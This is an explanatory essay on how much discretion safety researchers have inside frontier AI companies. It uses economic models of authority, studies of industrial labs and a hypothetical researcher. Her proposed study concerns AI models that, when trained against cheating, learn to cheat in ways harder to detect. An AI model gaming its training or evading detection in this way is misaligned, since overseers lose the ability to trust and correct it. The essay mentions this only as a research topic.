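# How much discretion individual researchers have over safety work inside AI companies

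## What discretion means and how safety work is organised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models, and each employs researchers to make those models less likely to cause harm. This safety work ranges from long-term research on systems that do not yet exist to tests in the days before a launch. The companies also do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety researchers often disagree with their employers, and with one another, about which problems matter most. How far they can act on their own views depends on their discretion, meaning their freedom to choose what to work on and how, without needing someone else's approval.

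A hypothetical example shows where a researcher needs approval. Leila has spent two years on the safety team of a large AI company. She suspects that when developers train a model out of one kind of cheating, it learns to cheat in ways that are harder to spot, and she wants six months to test this. She would need several training runs on an unreleased company model, one engineer, and AI agents to write much of the code. Companies differ in how many of the following steps they require and in what order.

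### The path of a proposal

Leila goes to her manager first. He wants to know how the result could change anything the company does, and who will work on it with her. He has a group of fifteen and has not followed the research on cheating, and after half an hour he says yes. He makes the decision on paper, but Leila makes it in practice, since only she can tell whether the idea is any good. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the terms for this. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it may lie with whoever is better informed. A manager can always overrule a subordinate, but will tend to rubber-stamp the proposal if the subordinate knows far more and the two want roughly the same thing.

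Each team also has a charter, a written or unwritten understanding of what the team is for, who leads it and what it may claim from the company. Leila's team exists to catch misbehaviour in finished models, but her study would change how a model learns during training, which is another team's responsibility. That team's lead knows the subject as well as Leila does and has a schedule to protect, so Leila can't expect automatic approval.

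Compute, meaning time on the specialised chips used to train, study and run AI models, is harder still. Leila's team has enough for a small pilot but not for the full study. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a company might divide its chips. In the model, safety research competes with capability research and paying customers for the same stock, so whatever one gets the others lose. Someone well above Leila's manager therefore has to weigh her training runs against a product or a new model.

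*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between direction-setting, which is deciding what questions to investigate and what experiments to run, and authorisation, which is approving go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Its examples of authorisation include scaling up experiments. The paper makes this distinction for AI agents, but it applies to human research too. Leila set the direction of her pilot but needs someone else to authorise the larger study.

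She also needs access to the model. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are among the company's most valuable secrets, so security staff might let her run the model but not copy it. If she wants to look at real customers' conversations, the people responsible for privacy will also have a view on whether she should.

Leila's performance review comes in the fourth month. Nobody has forbidden her study, but it will be half-finished and have no results, while a colleague who spent the same months fixing a product will have plenty. She may well reduce the study's scope before the review so that she has some results to show.

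Last, Leila needs permission to publish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the publishing terms he settled before joining. He needs the company's sign-off for public writing about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. These are one person's terms, and he already had a public reputation to bargain with. Under the same terms, Leila could publish her opinions about AI risk without asking, but not the results of her study.

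Even if everyone approves a researcher's proposal, the resulting study may differ a good deal from the one she proposed. It may have two training runs instead of six, use an older model, produce an interim result timed for her review, and lead to a paper that omits the most interesting numbers. Counting rejected proposals would miss these changes and make her seem entirely free.

### Choosing the problem and choosing the method

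Leila's position fits a distinction that the management scholar Lotte Bailyn drew long before AI companies existed. *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (Bailyn, 1984), a report that became a journal article the following year, separates strategic from operational autonomy. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose the research problem, and operational autonomy is the freedom to choose how to attack a problem that someone else has set, within given limits on resources. Bailyn treated the two as independent and placed people and tasks on a grid with one axis for each, running from 1 (low) to 9 (high).

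On that grid, Leila might put herself at 8 for strategic autonomy, because she chose the question, and at 3 for operational autonomy, because she needed a signature to start a large run, open a dataset or bring in an engineer. Now suppose the company reorganises, and its leaders ask her to find out before the next launch whether the new model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. She had no part in choosing this question, but she designs the test, hires the contractors and decides when the evidence is good enough, and nobody checks each step. Her scores are now something like 2 for strategic autonomy and 8 for operational autonomy. If a survey asked only whether she had "autonomy", she might give the same middling answer both times.

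Bailyn hypothesised that technical staff generally do best with more operational than strategic autonomy, especially early in a career, and that laboratories go wrong when they promise the freedom to choose problems and then control the work through sign-offs. This seems sensible for many engineers. It fits safety researchers less well because they so often disagree with their employers about which risks to study, and freedom over how to study a risk is limited comfort to someone who thinks it is the wrong one.

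The wording on resource limits in Bailyn's definition also matters more here than it might elsewhere. If Leila has only enough compute for small models, she can use any method that works on them and would still count as operationally free, even if she can't use any of the methods that would answer her question.

Other ways of dividing up research do not match Bailyn's exactly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe AI research as a sequence in which people generate and rank ideas, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results. Strategic autonomy mostly concerns the start of that sequence, and operational autonomy the later steps. Direction-setting, as Pistillo and colleagues use the term, includes some of both because it covers choosing experiments as well as questions. A figure for who sets direction would therefore not show which kind of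 autonomy a researcher had.

A team's research agenda can be top-down, meaning that leaders set it, or bottom-up, meaning that it grows from projects individual researchers propose. Leila's first study was bottom-up and her second was top-down. Most programmes are probably a mixture, in which a leader chooses the broad area and researchers argue for projects within it. *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, a study of industrial projects, treats autonomy as a delegation of decision rights and gives two reasons for companies to delegate: researchers can make more competent decisions about a specific problem, and being allowed to decide motivates them.

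### The kinds of safety work

How much this constrains a researcher depends partly on what she works on and whether she could do the same work elsewhere.

Long-range alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist, pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it is close to philosophy and needs little except time. Carlsmith was near the end of a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic, partly to learn what putting such a plan into practice would involve. Experiments that test a training method on a leading model, such as Leila's first study, also need large amounts of compute and access that only the developer can give.

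The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes interpretability as the attempt to work out why and how AI models do what they do. Much of this work requires access to a model's weights. Some developers publish theirs, so university groups can do serious interpretability research, though not on the newest closed models. Even inside a company, a researcher's agenda can change. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work it could check on current models. Such a change narrows the strategic autonomy of a researcher who still prefers the older goal, even if there are good reasons for it.

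Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They usually take far less compute than training, but testers need early access to the model to get results before its public release. Outside testers can do this work only if the company gives them access.

Safeguards on products include filters that block certain requests, changes to the model's own behaviour, and checks before release. Much of this work falls to responsible AI practitioners, employees whose job is to find and reduce harms from a company's AI products, such as bias or privacy loss. The work is hard to do from outside the company because it means altering the product, and it is difficult even for employees. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), told the interviewer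 Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the company's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change made for safety can interfere with other requirements in unforeseen ways. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they cannot fix everything. Shah added that his team increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, more than people looking for the ideal solution and a paper to go with it. People in such jobs may have a lot of operational autonomy but very little strategic autonomy.

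Policy and societal research studies how AI will affect jobs, institutions or security, and what rules might help. It seldom needs an unreleased model or much compute, and a lot of it is done outside the companies. The exception is research that depends on the companies' private data, such as records of how people use a product or how staff spend their time.

A researcher whose work could move to a university or a non-profit has an alternative if her employer refuses it. Leila needs both the unreleased model and the chips, so she would have to persuade another AI company, and a refusal would set her back much more.

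The line between safety work and other work is uncertain. Gan notes that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. A better way of detecting when a model cheats, for example, may also make the model do what customers ask more reliably, so two managers could honestly classify the project differently.

### Four constraints and the evidence about them

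Four constraints recur in Leila's case. Compute limits which experiments she can run and how large they can be. Her team's charter determines which problems the group may take up and whose agreement it needs. Promotion criteria favour some kinds of result over others, which affects what she proposes. Product pressure from launches, customers and rivals can move her to another task or bring her deadline forward.

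Several kinds of evidence bear on how tightly these constraints bind researchers. Economic theory predicts who will choose a project, given assumptions about what the researcher and the employer each know and want. Studies of earlier industrial laboratories are based on observing researchers and managers, but in other industries. Company records show budgets, reorganisations and launches, mostly from the employer's side. Interviews and surveys provide more detail about daily work but depend on who agrees to talk. Publication counts cover finished work that a company let researchers publish. People who stayed and people who left can describe particular decisions, but both have reasons to view those decisions favourably or unfavourably. Carlsmith himself lists salary and shares among the things that could distort an insider's views.

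No company publishes a direct measure of discretion. One would be feasible, since Bailyn measured it by asking 18 laboratory professionals to mark their own position on the grid. Of the things Chan and colleagues urge companies to track, the closest are how they distribute compute, how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. All three would be useful, but none shows who made the decisions. A safety team could have thousands of chips but an agenda written entirely by executives, while a team with fewer chips chose its own problems.

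Companies also have reasons to keep such figures private. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity and individual privacy may justify showing some measures only to auditors or government officials, and on a small safety team a table of who needed whose approval could easily identify people. Pistillo and colleagues, who looked at how much of the companies' research AI agents now do, found that disclosure about how that research is organised is voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own metrics. They report that an outside assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much compute went to safety, but that this check was dropped from the scope partway through.

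Outside investigators who are given access work under similar limits. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, let the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* redact non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have withdrawn partway through. The report leaves out some details that supported its main claims, without explicitly marking the omissions.

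A company's files might contain Leila's proposal, the cuts to it and the emails about chips, but even someone with full access to them would find nothing about the study she thought of the following year and decided not to propose.

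## What economic theory predicts about who chooses the research

A researcher may never propose a study because she expects to be overruled. Economists have modeled how this happens and when an employer does better to let her choose. The three models below assume that the employer and the researcher want somewhat different things, which fits many disagreements over safety work. The models were developed with other industries in mind, so the applications to AI companies here are inferences.

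### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a researcher face several projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out badly, so neither wants to pick one blindly. Each can put in effort to find out what the projects are worth. Effort is defined as the probability of finding out, so a manager whose effort is 0.4 has a 40% chance of learning everything about the projects and otherwise learns nothing.

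If the manager has formal authority and learns what the projects are worth, he picks his own favourite, whatever the researcher recommends. If only she knows, he approves her favourite because he expects to benefit from it. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. So she has real authority only when she alone knows what the projects are worth. If he delegates formal authority to her, she picks her favourite whenever she knows, and takes his suggestion when only he knows.

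In symbols, E is the manager's effort and e the researcher's. His favourite project pays him B, and hers pays her b. Her favourite pays him αB, and his pays her βb, where α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests agree. The effort costs them g_P(E) and g_A(e). When the manager keeps control, the expected payoffs are:

- manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- researcher: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

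When he delegates, they become:

- manager: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)
- researcher: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. That gives the first-order conditions, in which g′ is the cost of a little more effort:

- manager in control: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)
- researcher in control: (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

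Suppose Leila and her manager each get 1 from their own favourite and 0.5 from the other's. His effort, E, reduces his payoff by E², and her effort, e, reduces hers by e². If he keeps control, the conditions are 2E = 1 − 0.5e and 2e = 1 − E, which give E = 0.43, e = 0.29 and a payoff for him of about 0.33. The table compares this with delegation, and with a case in which their interests are closer and her choice gives him 0.8.

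| Her choice gives him | Who has formal authority | His effort | Her effort | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Manager | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Leila | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | Manager | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | Leila | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

He should keep control in the first case and give it up in the second. The better option changes when her choice gives him about 0.63.

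She puts in less effort when he has control, because she chooses e so that (1 − E)b = g_A′(e). The more likely he is to find out for himself and overrule her, the less her own knowledge is worth to her, so she does less to acquire it. This happens even if he never refuses anything. In the 0.8 case, he would gain if he could bind himself to an effort of one sixth. Her effort would rise to 0.42 and his payoff from 0.39 to 0.42, nearly as good as full delegation. But she has no reason to believe a mere promise, since once she is working hard, he does better by looking more closely than he said he would.

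A manager can make the promise believable by being too busy to break it. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when it gives a manager more subordinates than would be worthwhile if their effort stayed the same. Leila's manager, who has a group of fifteen, may be a better boss because he is overstretched. Aghion and Tirole also predict that a manager will keep decisions on subjects he already knows well, where he gains little from anyone else's initiative. If that holds at AI companies, a researcher should have more discretion over a question that is unfamiliar to her leaders than over something like the standard training process, which they have probably spent years on.

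The model also applies to whether Leila shares early information that would help her manager investigate. Sharing it makes him more likely to find his own favourite project, which gives her β, and less likely to approve hers, which she would have found with probability e. When he has control, she gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. In the example β is 0.5 and e is 0.29, so she tells him. If she thought his favourite nearly worthless, so that β was only 0.2, she would keep the information to herself. A company that overrules its safety researchers on matters they care about may therefore also hear less from them.

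Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In the main game, pairs chose among face-down cards that stood for projects, and paid for a chance to see them all. The "managers" could hand the final choice to their partners, but did so in only about 40% of the cases where it would have earned them more. They predicted their partners' effort fairly well, so misjudgment doesn't explain their reluctance. They seem to have disliked being overruled, since those who had just been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round. People with authority worked harder than the model predicts, while 30% to 50% of those without it made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing.

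These were short games for modest sums, and a researcher who has spent years on a problem is unlikely to stop work because someone else makes the final decision. Still, both departures from the model make the problem worse: people hold on to authority even when it costs them money, and losing it discourages some subordinates more than the payoffs can explain. The model's main predictions about when effort and delegation rise or fall held up well. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013), a survey of research on real firms, also found that agreement between the parties' preferences helps explain how much firms delegate.

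### Freedom and focus

Aghion and Tirole treat a project as a single decision, but research usually takes several steps to produce something a company can sell. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008), Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein ask which of those steps belong in a university, where scientists choose their own approach, and which belong in a firm, where a manager can choose for them.

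At each step a scientist looks at the problem and finds that she prefers one of two approaches. The practical one may carry the work to the next step. The other interests her more but does nothing for the project. Let f be the chance that she prefers the practical approach, p the chance that it succeeds, and V the value of success. A free scientist produces fpV on average and a directed one pV. But scientists like to choose, and a firm that directs them has to pay extra, an assumption the authors support with evidence from biologists' job offers. If the extra wage is m, direction wins when

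(1 − f)pV > m.

With f = 0.6, p = 0.5 and m = 1, the left side is 0.2V, so direction pays once V is above 5.

Aghion and colleagues derive the extra wage from how much scientists dislike working on the approach they didn't want. If a scientist would need z in extra pay to accept that work, and she expects to be assigned it with probability 1 − f, she asks for (1 − f)z more. The 1 − f cancels from both sides, and the rule becomes pV > z. In the example, an extra wage of 1 means that z is 2.5, and the threshold is again V = 5. In this model, how often a scientist agrees with the firm doesn't affect whether it gives her freedom, because direction makes a difference only when they disagree, and the extra wage compensates her only for those occasions.

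The argument for early freedom comes from working backwards from a project's last step. In a simple example, a project has five steps and a final value of 40, free scientists work for nothing, and directed scientists are paid 1 per step. The chance of success at each step is 0.5 with direction and 0.3 without, so the last step is worth 0.5 × 40 − 1 = 19 with direction and 0.3 × 40 = 12 without. Success at the fourth step is then worth 19, because it lets the project move on to the fifth. The earlier steps are valued in the same way.

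| Step | Value of success | Worth if directed | Worth if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 19 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 3.25 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Freedom is better for the first two steps and direction for the last three. An early success is worth little because so much can still go wrong, so the extra wage needed to direct researchers matters more than the chance that free researchers will occasionally work on something else. A firm that directed all five steps would expect to lose money, so it would never begin.

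Aghion and colleagues assume that a university can commit to giving scientists freedom at the early steps of research, but a firm can't. A manager who sees which approach is practical will want people working on it, and can get his way by buying equipment that suits nothing else. Another version of their model allows for firms such as 3M and Google, which have let some staff spend a day a week on their own research. In that version, a manager has to work to find out which approach is practical, and he works harder at it as the value of success rises, so supervision tightens as a project nears completion.

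Aghion and Tirole's result seems to point the other way. When a product will soon be out of date, each week of checking loses sales, so a hurried manager is more likely to approve whatever his staff suggest. Both results could hold at an AI company before a launch. Leila might lose her say over which problem she works on, which Bailyn calls strategic autonomy, but gain operational autonomy because nobody has time to question how she solves it.

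The model doesn't fit long-range safety work well, because V is what a finished product would earn, and some of that work may never earn the company much. If V is small at every step, the company has no reason to direct the researchers, but it may also have no reason to pay them. Aghion and Tirole likewise find that managers are more willing to delegate decisions that matter little to them. A safety team may have a great deal of freedom because the company trusts its judgement or because its findings don't affect anything the company cares about, and in quiet times it would be hard to tell which.

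Universities also can't always take over the early steps. Leila's study needs an unreleased model and a lot of compute, so she can only do it under direction.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Leila could also drop her study even if she had complete freedom. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers people who divide limited effort among several tasks. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly capture curiosity, so the bonus would make teachers work harder at basic skills, partly by taking time from everything else.

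Suppose a researcher splits her time between a task her employer can measure and one it can't, and that, apart from pay, she cares only about her total hours. She will work on both only if another hour brings her the same return on each. If the unmeasured task brings no reward, any bonus on the measured task, however small, will lead her to spend all her hours on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the employer gets nothing without it, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if she doesn't mind risk. The fixed wage works because they assume that people enjoy some amount of work for its own sake and, within that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks.

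The same logic applies if safety work has some reward of its own. Suppose an hour of launch work is worth w to a researcher and an hour of long-range safety work is worth 0.1w + 0.3. The 0.3 is the value she places on safety work in itself, and the 0.1w reflects the fact that it occasionally produces something a reviewer can count. At w = 0.2, safety work is worth 0.32 an hour and launch work 0.2, so she does safety work. At w = 0.4, the figures are 0.34 and 0.4, so she switches to launch work even though safety work is worth more to her than it was before. The two are equal when w is one third, and she chooses launch work whenever w is higher than that.

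Here w can stand for anything that rewards visible results, including promotion. The sudden switch comes from the assumption that all hours are interchangeable. Most people tire of one kind of work, so a real researcher would probably cut her safety hours gradually. Launch work may also teach her things that make the safety research easier. In that case, a bonus for launches does less damage to the research, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a larger bonus could even be worthwhile.

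Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the tasks into separate jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for something closer to a flat wage. This is a good argument for a separate long-range safety team whose members don't compete with product staff for the same bonuses. It helps less with pre-launch product checks, where the careful work and the fast work are often the same task, and they admit that employers can't always separate quality from output.

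A separate team may also face more restrictions on side activities. An employer who can't reward good work directly can still make the alternatives less attractive, so Holmstrom and Milgrom expect the tightest limits on side activities in jobs where performance is hard to measure. For example, an official on a fixed salary can't make the personal calls in office hours that a salesperson on commission can. Long-range safety researchers look more like the official. A flat wage would remove their financial incentive to do launch work, but their employer would have more reason to restrict what else they did.

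### The case for direction

These models omit or barely include several good reasons for a company to direct its researchers. One is that teams' choices have to fit together. If a safety team builds a detector for one kind of cheating while the training team changes how models learn, the detector may be useless by the time it is ready. This suggests that someone above both teams should decide.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies two divisions whose managers each know their own circumstances and can report them honestly or not. Central control works better when the managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need to coordinate is large. When their interests are close enough, the divisions do better by deciding for themselves, even if coordination is very important. Each manager knows that a clash would hurt their own division,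 so they listen to each other. If headquarters decides, each expects it to impose a compromise and exaggerates their case beforehand. In the 1920s, Alfred Sloan of General Motors set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas while the divisions kept their authority. An AI company could do the same with its safety and training teams if they want roughly the same thing.

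Compute is a stronger reason to limit researchers' discretion. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a manager with several subordinates, projects compete only for the manager's attention. But chips come from a common stock, as in Gan's model. If ten researchers each want a fifth of their team's chips, at least five won't get what they want, however good their ideas. Each knows her own project best but has little reason to work out what the other nine are worth, so someone else has to compare them. The company can leave researchers more room by giving each team a fixed compute budget and letting it decide how to use it, but whoever sets the budget still decides whether a study as large as Leila's is possible.

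Researchers can also be wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's model, anyone who finds out about the projects learns exactly what they are worth, so the manager's only risk in delegating to Leila is that she wants something different from him. Suppose instead that she is sure of her choice, but that it gives him 0.8 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. He gains from delegating only if her choice gives him more than about 0.63 on average, so she has to be right nearly four times in five, which is hard in a young field. The model also assumes that managers don't make mistakes, but a manager following fifteen people's work will make many. The decision to delegate therefore depends on how her error rate compares with his, and the theory doesn't supply either number.

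A company can let researchers start work without approval and keep the power to stop it later. In Aghion and Tirole's account of this arrangement, stopping the work involves some loss, so the manager steps in only when the loss from letting it continue would be large. This preserves more of the subordinate's initiative than prior approval would. The arrangement would suit a small pilot, but not an experiment that could do serious harm before anyone could stop it.

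### People outside the company

In all of these calculations, the best arrangement is the one that brings the most to the company, or to the company and its staff together. Aghion and colleagues do refer to a social planner, but their planner adds up the value of the finished product and any new lines of research, subtracts the cost of the research, and leaves out harm to anyone else. This is a serious omission for safety work, because much of its purpose is to prevent harm to other people.

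In the first worked case, where Leila's choice gives her manager 0.5, he does better by about 0.03 if he keeps control. Her project goes ahead 16% of the time under his control and 43% of the time under delegation. Suppose that her project would also spare people outside the company some harm, and that his would do nothing for them. If that harm is worth more than about 0.12 on the same scale, they lose more from his keeping control than he gains. He still keeps control, because nothing in the model gives him a reason to count their loss.

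The law could give an employer a reason to care about harm by making the company pay for it. But Aghion and Tirole note that firms liable for what their subordinates do may split off risky activities that they would have managed better themselves.

Outsiders don't always gain when researchers have more freedom. To study cheating, Leila may have to train a model that cheats well, and her results might help someone else train one to cheat on purpose. If that danger outweighs the benefit of her research, outsiders are better off with the manager in charge. When a researcher and her employer disagree, it is often about whether the danger outweighs the benefit, and an economic model of authority can't settle that.

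Aghion and Tirole come closest to the question when they discuss orders. They say that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. But they base this on the burden to the employee, and their model does not include the people the pollution would harm.

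## What studies of earlier research laboratories found

Sociologists began interviewing scientists and managers in company laboratories decades before economists built models of such laboratories. They wanted to know whether people who had learned at university to choose their own problems could work happily for a business. Some of the scientists had a complaint Leila would recognise, that the company had hired them for their judgement and then wouldn't let them use it.

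### Professional norms and company control

The sociologists expected conflict between scientists and the companies that employed them, because university scientists publish freely and care a great deal about the opinion of others in their field, while companies want products and often secrecy. They called employees who looked to their field for approval "cosmopolitans" and those who looked to their employer "locals". A cosmopolitan chemist might hardly mind missing a promotion if chemists elsewhere admired her latest paper, so a manager had little influence over her through the usual rewards.

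Simon Marcson's 1960 book *The Scientist in American Industry* described a clash between two kinds of authority. Under executive authority, a manager decides because of his position. Under colleague authority, scientists settle questions among themselves, giving the most weight to whoever knows most. Scientists arrived from university expecting colleague authority but joined organisations built on executive authority.

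William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry*, published two years later, paid more attention to how companies coped. They put scientists in charge of other scientists, allowed some publication, and set up a second career ladder so that a good researcher could be promoted without becoming a manager. Kornhauser thought some of the tension was useful. A laboratory that followed only professional standards might produce nothing the company could use, and one that ignored them would struggle to keep good scientists.

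Todd La Porte's *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* (1965) looked for seven sources of strain in one industrial laboratory and found only two. The laboratory kept scientific and managerial roles apart, and its scientists and managers had similar backgrounds and attitudes. A study of one laboratory can't show how common this was, and anyone who couldn't tolerate working there had probably left before the interviews. Forty years later, *Work roles and careers of R&D scientists* (2005) still called the tension between scientific and industrial goals a central problem, and described companies that tried to ease it by building closer ties with universities.

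Leila's manager may well share her training, which would remove some of these strains, but they could still disagree about which danger is most urgent.

For *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews surveyed about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 university, government and industrial laboratories, and compared their answers with colleagues' ratings of their work and with counts of their papers, patents and reports. Autonomy was associated with better work mainly in departments with moderate coordination. In the loosest departments, the most autonomous people tended to do worse, perhaps because they had little contact with anyone who might challenge them. These are correlations, and good scientists may earn autonomy as well as benefit from it.

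A much smaller study, *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs*, compared 32 scientists who worked alone on their projects, some with a lot of autonomy and some with little. Among those doing development work, the more autonomous scientists enjoyed their work more and got on better with other people. The study found no such difference among those doing research. This is surprising if researchers need freedom most, but with 32 people in four groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

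### Freedom over problems and control over methods

Bailyn found that most of the scientists she met at two industrial laboratories did not want to be left alone, although by the 1980s many managers had come to believe that scientists did. She interviewed 16 people in depth at one laboratory and 14 at the other, and judged that only two of the first group and three of the second wanted the freedom of an academic scientist. Many of the others said that good problems were hard to find and that they would rather someone told them what the company needed.

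The managers' mistaken belief did harm from the start. Recruiters competed for the best graduates by promising more exploratory work than the job involved. New staff then got little guidance, because managers thought training would offend a professional. One researcher had discovered that it was possible to "do a perfect job and still be a flop", and some learned only at their annual review that they had spent the year on something the company didn't value.

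Managers still had to deliver something useful to the company. They didn't like to assign problems, so they controlled the methods by requiring a series of approvals. Researchers who had supposedly chosen their own direction had no say in hiring a technician or in how many people worked on a project, which one of them called "the wrong place for controls".

The 18 people whom Bailyn asked to mark their position on her grid averaged 5.3 for strategic autonomy and 5.9 for operational autonomy, but individual scores varied widely. Seven people had more operational autonomy, five had more strategic autonomy, and six had equal amounts. Of the three people with far more say over the problem than the method, two had been there for less than a year. Four people scored high on both, and three of those had been there for more than 15 years, held senior technical posts and ranked in the top quarter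 of their groups. This suggests that full discretion came late, to people with a strong record, although those who never got it may have left.

The two scores also tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.48, although Bailyn treated them as independent. The sample is so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.8.

One scientist with patents and published papers told her that his managers respected him and left him alone, but that this also closed off his chances of promotion. He enjoyed it when a new supervisor finally gave him a specific device to develop. His freedom seems to have been partly a sign that nobody was relying on his work.

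Bailyn's finding about sign-offs probably applies to AI companies better than her finding about what scientists want. Her interviewees mostly wanted to have an effect on the company and were happy to let it choose the problem. A safety researcher may want to have an effect just as much, but on a problem that the company considers a low priority.

### What scientists give up for freedom

Other evidence shows that scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. It comes from comparing the job offers that individual biologists received at the same time. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein relied on this evidence when they assumed that a firm has to pay extra to direct its scientists.

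Suppose a strong biologist is offered $120,000 for a job that forbids publishing and $110,000 for one that allows it, while a weaker biologist is offered $95,000 and $85,000. If the strong one takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, comparing their salaries would suggest that freedom comes with an extra $15,000, though each was offered $10,000 less for the job with more freedom. In the real data, too, the lower pay for jobs with more freedom appears only when comparing offers to the same person. The difference remains when academic jobs are excluded.

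This contradicts Bailyn less than it seems to. Most of her interviewees had already chosen industry, and being allowed to publish isn't the same as choosing what to study. A job offer also records only the freedom a company promises, and some of Bailyn's recruits had accepted such promises and been disappointed.

*The Price of Silence* (2011) examined how much more a scientist would need to be paid to stop publishing. Scientists who valued publication mainly because it helped them get jobs wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more. A company that restricts publication and pays everyone the same premium would therefore tend to lose some of the scientists it most wants to keep.

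### Longer grants and fewer conditions

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. They approved the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He instead put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

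*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether scientists take more risks when their funder encourages it. It compares ordinary NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research.

| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A scientist | A project with agreed results |
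| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What a reviewer sees | Five papers, a short plan and an oral defence | A long record and preliminary results |
| Response to early failure | Lenient at the first review | Unforgiving at renewal |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gives scientists two more years of declining support after ending their appointments. Its first review was lenient. It ended about 16% of appointments, and a scientist's recent output made little difference to the decision. The second review ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and recent output mattered a good deal.

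The study covered 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and his co-authors excluded scientists with no close match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before the appointments. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

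Howard Hughes scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, based on a comparison group. They also published 55% more papers that ranked in the top 5% for citations and 97% more in the top 1%. They changed subject more and worked on newer topics. The two groups' output stayed close for the first three years and diverged only four or five years after appointment, so anyone evaluating the scheme after two years would have concluded that it had no effect.

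The scientists also had 35% more failures, meaning papers that received fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of riskier research. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the share that failed seems to have barely changed. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods. The increase in outstanding papers is better evidence that the kind of work they did changed.

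It's also hard to separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the other advantages that came with it. Howard Hughes scientists had generous budgets, prestige, and detailed advice from leading people in their field. They didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money. The selectors may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new, and matching scientists on their past papers wouldn't correct for that.

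Capecchi himself had the more restrictive kind of grant. He could ignore the reviewers because nobody controlled how he spent his time until the grant came up for renewal four years later.

### Projects without approval

Bootlegging in a company is work on an idea that has no formal support, often done out of sight of senior managers but intended to benefit the company. The evidence on it used to be thin. Masoudnia (2012) found only a handful of studies, mostly of one or a few cases, and they disagreed about why people did it and how it turned out.

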